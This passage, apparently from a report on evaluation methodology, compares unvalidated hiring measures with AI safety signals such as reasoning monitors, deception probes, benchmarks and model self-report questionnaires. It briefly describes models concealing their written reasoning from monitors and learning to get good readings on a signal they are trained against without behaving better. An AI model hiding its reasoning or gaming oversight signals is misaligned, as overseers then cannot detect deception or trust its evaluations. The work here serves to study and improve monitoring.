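Teams can make their results easier to reuse by recording each study's exact model version, what is known about the model's training, the system prompt, the tools, the kind of users and the grader. The National Research Council could not explain the decline in the GATB's validity because nobody had kept comparable records for the newer studies.

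### How a signal loses its value

A signal can also lose validity gradually while a team continues to rely on it. AISI's report on monitoring suggests this may be happening to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down, and they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. The same monitor may therefore miss more on newer models than it did on older ones.

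A signal's incremental validity can rise because another signal gets worse. Suppose a monitor that reads reasoning correlates 0.60 with deception, a probe correlates 0.40 with it, and the two correlate 0.50 with each other. The monitor alone has an R² of 0.36, and the probe adds only 0.013. Now suppose that models write down less of their reasoning, so the monitor's correlation with deception falls to 0.40 and its correlation with the probe falls to 0.30. The probe then adds 0.086, more than six times as much, even though its own correlation with deception is still 0.40. Together, the two predict deception less well than before, with R² falling from 0.37 to 0.25. AISI says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

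A team shouldn't conclude from one weak result that a signal has decayed. If two studies have 68 cases each and the true correlation is 0.25 in both, their results will often differ by 0.15 and occasionally by 0.30. Reliably detecting a real drop from 0.30 to 0.20 takes about 1,400 independent cases in each study. A team can feasibly collect that many transcripts but not that many models, so a benchmark's ability to rank models could decline gradually for years without anyone noticing.

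Some warning signs appear sooner and need few or no new outcome data:

- The signal's average or spread on ordinary traffic shifts after a model update.
- The share of flags that reviewers confirm falls. This can also mean that the behavior has become rarer, so the team should check whether the signal still catches a fixed set of known bad cases.
- User complaints or other monitors turn up bad cases that the signal scored as safe.
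- The model writes less reasoning on tasks of the same difficulty, if the signal depends on that text.
- The developer starts using the signal, or a close relative of it, in training.

Training against the signal is reason enough for a new study, even if the readings look normal, because the model may have learned to get good readings without behaving better. After any of the other signs, a team can start by labeling a few hundred recent cases, some chosen at random and some from those with high scores. If the signal does clearly worse on these than the old study predicted, the team should stop relying on the old figure until it has repeated the full comparison with the baseline.

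## How measures without validity evidence stay in use

For decades, employers have used hiring methods that predicted job performance poorly, or that only duplicated information they could get more cheaply. Psychologists tested several of these methods against a baseline and published disappointing results, but many employers kept using them. Graphology, unstructured interviews and tests of emotional intelligence are well-studied examples, and the reasons they stayed in use also apply to much of AI evaluation.

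### Graphology

Graphologists infer personality from features of handwriting, such as its size, slant and spacing. King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, cite two 1990s estimates of the share of French organizations that used graphology in hiring, 38% and 93%.

When the handwriting sample is a short autobiography, the text contains information about the applicant. A fair test therefore compares graphologists with people who read the same text but know nothing about graphology. *The predictive validity of graphological inferences* (Neter and Ben-Shakhar, 1989) pooled 17 studies in which 63 graphologists and 51 other people judged 1,223 samples.

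When the text was informative, the graphologists' judgments correlated at 0.15 to 0.18 with a general measure of the writers' performance. The range for all judges was 0.14 to 0.21, and psychologists with no knowledge of graphology did better than the graphologists on every dimension. In the few studies where the text was neutral, the graphologists' validity was close to zero. Their modest success with autobiographies therefore probably came from what the applicants wrote.

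*Can Graphology Predict Occupational Success?* (1986) tested this explanation. Graphologists and a clinical psychologist rated bank employees from handwritten biographies, and their ratings mostly correlated between 0.2 and 0.3 with supervisors' ratings. The researchers then extracted facts such as education from the biographies and combined them in a simple equation, which predicted better than any of the human judges. In a second study, graphologists tried to identify which of eight professions each of 40 successful professionals belonged to, using handwriting samples with identical text, and did not do significantly better than chance.

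King and Koehler investigated why people believe in graphology. They gave 78 students a book of 40 handwriting samples, all copies of the same recipe. They paired each sample at random with a made-up personality profile, so handwriting and personality were unrelated on average. After 15 minutes with the book, the students reported many of the links that graphologists claim, such as one between large handwriting and egotism.

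Half of the books reversed every personality score, so any chance correlation in one version had the opposite sign in the other. Yet the average judgments from the two versions had a correlation of 0.83. The students were mostly responding to associations between the words, such as "large" and "egotistical". A separate group had rated how similar in meaning the handwriting and personality terms were, and these ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in the links the students perceived.

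### Unstructured interviews

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer can ask each candidate different questions. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, had 76 students each interview a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grade average for one semester. The interviewers also received the student's course schedule and previous grade average. Most of them also predicted the grade average of a student they had not interviewed, using background information alone.

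The predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.31 after an interview and 0.61 without one. Using the previous grade average alone would have given 0.65. The interviewers had that average, and the researchers had told them it was the best statistical predictor. Dana and colleagues attribute the loss to dilution, the tendency to rely less on good information when irrelevant information comes with it.

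In some interviews, the interviewee secretly gave arbitrary answers after the halfway break, choosing yes or no by the first letters of the last two words in each question. The interviewers' predictions were no less accurate than after honest interviews. The interviewers also rated these interviews about as useful (3.31 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.00 for honest yes-or-no answers and 3.12 for a free conversation).

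An anecdote in the paper illustrates how interviewers can find meaning in almost anything. A candidate misunderstood the starting time of her interview and arrived 25 minutes late, thinking she was five minutes early. The panel offered her the job and was impressed by how composed she had been despite being late.

In a second study, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them. Dana and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between predictions made with an interview (a correlation of 0.28) and without one (0.26). The two studies are good evidence that such interviews don't improve predictions much when grades are available. The evidence that interviews make predictions worse is weaker, because it comes mainly from the first study, where all the interviews concerned just seven grade averages from five students.

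In a third study, 169 students read a description of the experiment and ranked the conditions by how accurate they expected the predictions to be. Most (57%) ranked an interview with random answers above no interview.

### Emotional intelligence

Two kinds of test are called "emotional intelligence" tests. Ability tests have right and wrong answers, like other intelligence tests. In mixed questionnaires, people describe themselves across a broad range of traits and skills.

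The mixed emotional intelligence questionnaires seemed to be among the best predictors of job performance, with an estimated validity of 0.47 in one 2010 review. *Why does self-reported emotional intelligence predict job performance?* (2015), a meta-analysis by Dana Joseph and colleagues, lowered the estimate to 0.29 for supervisors' ratings. It then controlled for seven known measures: three personality traits, general mental ability, ability-based emotional intelligence, people's confidence in their own abilities and their ratings of their own performance. With these included, the questionnaires' standardized weight fell to −0.02, so they added essentially nothing to the prediction.

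Together, the seven measures had a multiple correlation of 0.79 with the questionnaire scores, so they accounted for about 62% of the variation in those scores. The remaining 38% might have contained something new about emotions, but it did not help predict performance.

The result depends heavily on which predictors are in the baseline. Joseph and Newman (2015), in *Emotional Intelligence*, report two earlier meta-analyses in which mixed questionnaires added 0.142 and 0.068 to R² beyond personality and general intelligence. Those baselines did not include self-confidence or self-rated performance. An employer with no other tests could therefore still find a mixed questionnaire useful, because it covers several known traits at once. The 2015 result is mainly evidence against the claim that mixed questionnaires measure something new.

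*Does leadership still not need emotional intelligence?* (Dasborough, Ashkanasy and colleagues, 2022) is an exchange of letters in which defenders and critics argue over the evidence. The defenders concede that much of the evidence available in 2009 was probably "flimsy", but say criticism led to better studies. They also point out that ability-based emotional intelligence kept a standardized weight of 0.19 in the 2015 analysis, even with all the other measures in the equation. This is a fair point, but a weight of that size corresponds to a gain in R² of at most 0.036 (0.19²).

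The defenders can also cite *The Incremental Validity of the Trait Emotional Intelligence Questionnaire (TEIQue)* (Andrei, Siegling and colleagues, 2016), which pooled 18 studies and found an average gain in R² of 0.06, mostly beyond standard personality traits. Those studies covered outcomes from many areas of life, so the result doesn't contradict the one for job performance.

The critics object that the defenders relied on relative importance analysis, which may be useful for other purposes but does not measure incremental validity. It divides the variation that an equation explains among all its predictors, including the variation they share. In one meta-analysis, self-reported emotional intelligence received 25.3% of the explained variation in subordinates' job satisfaction, although adding it raised R² by only 0.021. The critics also show that if four predictors are averaged into a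 fifth, the fifth can receive the largest share without raising R² at all.

### Why weak results did not end their use

All three methods look relevant. Handwriting varies from person to person, as personality does, and an interviewer meets the candidate. Grade averages and test scores seem crude by comparison. King and Koehler's experiment suggests that experience may not correct these impressions, because people can see the pattern they expect in data that doesn't contain it.

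Employers rarely have the data to discover that a hiring test doesn't work. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants would do the job well, and an employer hires 20 of them using a test that doesn't predict performance. About 14 of the 20 will do well, and the employer may credit the test. About 56 of the 80 rejected applicants would also have done well, but the employer never sees them work.

In 1979 the Texas legislature required the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students. The school took them from applicants it had rejected largely because of unstructured interviews, which made it possible to see how rejected applicants performed. Dana and colleagues report that by the end of their first year after medical school, these students did not differ meaningfully from those admitted initially in dropout rates, grades, clinical performance or honors.

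When researchers do measure outcomes, they often report a method's validity without a baseline, which can make a redundant method look useful. The interviewers' predictions had a validity of 0.31, which compared well with typical results for unstructured job interviews. Only the comparison with predictions made without an interview showed that it was poor. Similarly, a graphologist could truthfully advertise a positive correlation between handwriting assessments and job performance.

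Sellers and users of a measure have reasons not to investigate its validity further. Joseph and Newman complain that the main tests of emotional intelligence are proprietary and that the fees for a study of 200 people would be well over $1,000. The critics in the 2022 exchange add that circular results are hard to detect when a test's questions are hidden. One commercial questionnaire includes the statement "I fight with people", so a correlation between its scores and aggression would be unsurprising.

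Users may also have non-financial reasons to keep a measure. Interviewers may enjoy the freedom to follow their own judgment, and personnel executives in one survey believed most in unstructured interviews even when they knew the evidence favored structured methods. Candidates can dislike structure too. In *Novice Interviewees' Faulty Beliefs about Interview Structure*, Bonaccio and Powell (2020) held focus groups with 33 inexperienced interviewees and found that they thought structure hurt their chances.

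Interviews can also be useful for reasons other than prediction, since a candidate who has met the staff may be more likely to accept an offer. But interviews may also make hiring decisions worse by diluting better information. An employer could avoid this and still get the benefit by having candidates meet someone who doesn't make the hiring decision.

### The structured interview

A method that gives poor results can be improved rather than abandoned or defended. In a structured interview, for example, every candidate for a job gets the same questions, and interviewers score the answers by a common standard. This gives interviewers much less freedom to build a story around whatever the candidate happens to mention. Employers can also compare the scores with later job performance.

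Several reviews between 1988 and 1994 found that structured interviews predicted performance better than unstructured ones. In 2022, Sackett and colleagues examined whether earlier researchers had overestimated the validity of hiring methods. Their corrected estimate for structured interviews was lower than before, but still the highest of any method they examined.

The interview and graphology differ in validity, but the difference in their histories matters more. Researchers changed the interview in response to evidence, measured the new version, and lowered their estimate when a correction turned out to be wrong. Graphologists had a similar chance to revise their method when tests with neutral text gave results near zero. Employers could have kept the useful part simply by reading what applicants wrote and ignoring the handwriting.

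### The same causes in AI evaluation

Safety benchmarks easily look relevant because their questions cover dangerous subjects and their names refer to safety. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed (81%) tested only known risks with predetermined triggers. Only 72 specified which risks they left out, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms. Of those 36, 14 gave a principled reason for their severity scale. A score that counts a rude reply and a working weapon design as one failure each is of little use for forecasting harm.

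The problem extends beyond safety evaluations. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without these, a reader can't tell whether one model's higher score is due to chance, let alone whether it predicts anything.

Benchmark developers often don't learn what happens to their benchmarks after publication. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks in universities or companies for *Between Rigor and Reality*. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but said, "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used". This developer had planned to maintain the benchmark but lost the incentive. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark, and the other four had no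 plans to.

The participants who worked at companies did not rely on published benchmarks for their own safety decisions. They used adversarial testing, user logs and user feedback, and kept revising these methods as they learned more. Companies therefore have some of the outcome data that could validate public benchmarks, which the people who build the benchmarks usually lack. One participant thought companies often publish safety benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign", because a good score lets a company say its product is fine and a bad one has no clear consequences.

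Five interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. Li and colleagues recruited mainly through their own contacts, and the participants worked on subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health, so developers of tests for scheming or cyberattacks may have different experiences. The account is still plausible, because a developer who never hears about outcomes can't improve a benchmark's forecasts.

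The other causes that keep unvalidated hiring measures in use also apply to AI safety evaluations. If few models are seriously deceptive, nearly every model that a useless test approves will behave well, and the developer may credit the test. Models that fail a test, like GPT-6.1 Astra, have no deployment record to check the result against. A high correlation reported without a baseline can also mislead. The 0.91 for deployment simulation would have done so if OpenAI had not also published the previous model's rates.

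AI researchers have some advantages over employers. They can test the same model many times and can often run a new signal on an old model. Many benchmarks are public, so outsiders can read the questions, which they can't do with a proprietary questionnaire. But developers may train new models on published questions. One of the interviewed developers now estimates an expiration date for each published dataset.

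Some researchers publish results that count against their own methods, as the developers of activation oracles did when their tools added nothing beyond the transcript. Publishing such results is probably the best way to prevent AI safety measures from staying in use without validity evidence, as graphology did.

### Asking models to describe themselves

Questionnaires for language models show how a measure can pass many technical checks and still not predict behavior. Researchers had given models human personality tests and found that the answers did not match the models' behavior. One possible explanation was that human traits don't fit language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new questions about behaviors typical of these models, such as refusing too much or adding unnecessary disclaimers.

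Contreras asked 25 models from 17 developers each question 30 times. The questionnaire was good by the usual internal standards. The answers formed five traits, which had high internal consistency (at least 0.93) and reappeared in different halves of the data.

To measure behavior, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts that invited the traits without requiring them. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of the replies, and three language models rated all 2,500. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

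| Trait | Self-description and human ratings | Self-description and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings averaged 0.09 (interval −0.07 to 0.18). The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in them doesn't explain the low average. People and model judges agreed fairly well about which models were guarded, but the models' own answers didn't predict this. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as much more guarded than average.

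Verbosity is a partial exception, but its interval includes zero, and self-described verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote. Twenty-five models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship for any single trait. The study provides much stronger evidence against treating the questionnaire as a general guide to behavior.

Whether a questionnaire looks valid can depend on the outcome it is checked against. For responsiveness, questionnaire scores had a correlation of 0.53 with ratings from model judges, but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same models. A team that used only model judges might have considered the questionnaire validated. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.042) and comes from a single comparison, so it may be chance. But research on emotional intelligence found a similar pattern. The correlation between emotional intelligence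 and leadership was 0.59 when people rated themselves on both, and 0.12 when the ratings came from different sources.

Contreras also asked about the same behaviors through short scenarios with four possible responses. The models' rankings on these scenarios were unrelated to their rankings on the direct questions (average correlation of −0.07), so consistent answers to one kind of question were not even evidence of consistent answers to another.

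### When an unvalidated measure is reasonable

A new field has to start with unvalidated measures because validation requires data on outcomes, which take time to collect. If developers had waited for proof that a behavioral test predicts deception in deployment, they would have had no such test to run on the first models that could deceive. Structured interviews were also unvalidated when employers first tried them.

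This is a good defense of trying a measure, but it weakens the longer people use the measure without collecting outcomes. Two eminent psychologists endorsed graphology in 1933, and half a century later its users were still relying mostly on impressions. In AI, there is less time to collect outcomes because models change so quickly. A team can make provisional use meaningful by deciding at the start which outcome it will record and when it will compare the measure with that outcome.

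An unvalidated signal can do harm while it stays in use. A regression equation can give a useless signal a weight near zero, but a person who sees the signal may still be influenced by it. Dana and colleagues' first study suggests that extra information can lead people to rely less on good evidence. Before showing a new score to the staff who decide on releases, a team could test whether it improves their forecasts.

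The other defense is that many tests have purposes other than forecasting. If a stress test gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, its developers can fix the vulnerability without knowing how often users would trigger it. The benchmark developers Li and colleagues interviewed mentioned measuring progress, comparing models and holding companies accountable, but none listed forecasting rates of harm.

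Different uses of a safety test need different evidence. One confirmed failure is enough to show that a model can fail. A buyer choosing the safer of two models needs evidence that the test ranks models in the same order as their behavior in use would. A claim that a model will rarely cause harm is a forecast, even if it is based on a stress test. A company that uses a stress test to find flaws therefore can't defend it as only a stress test if it also presents a good score as evidence that the product is safe.

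### Questions for a newly popular signal

Before adopting a signal because others use it, a team can ask:

- What outcome is it supposed to predict, and has anyone measured that outcome? Agreement between repeated runs, or with a similar test, is not an answer.
- How well could someone predict the outcome from the same material without the signal? For graphology this meant giving the text to people who knew nothing about handwriting. For a probe, it means giving the transcript to a good text monitor.
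- Would users notice if the readings were random? A team can shuffle the scores between old cases and ask reviewers how useful they are. If reviewers like the shuffled scores as much as the real ones, their confidence is not evidence.
- Do the signal and the outcome come from the same source, such as one language model judging both?
- What happened to the cases that the signal rejected?
- Can people who don't profit from the signal inspect it and publish what they find?
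- What result would lead its supporters to change it or drop it, and by what date will they have the data?
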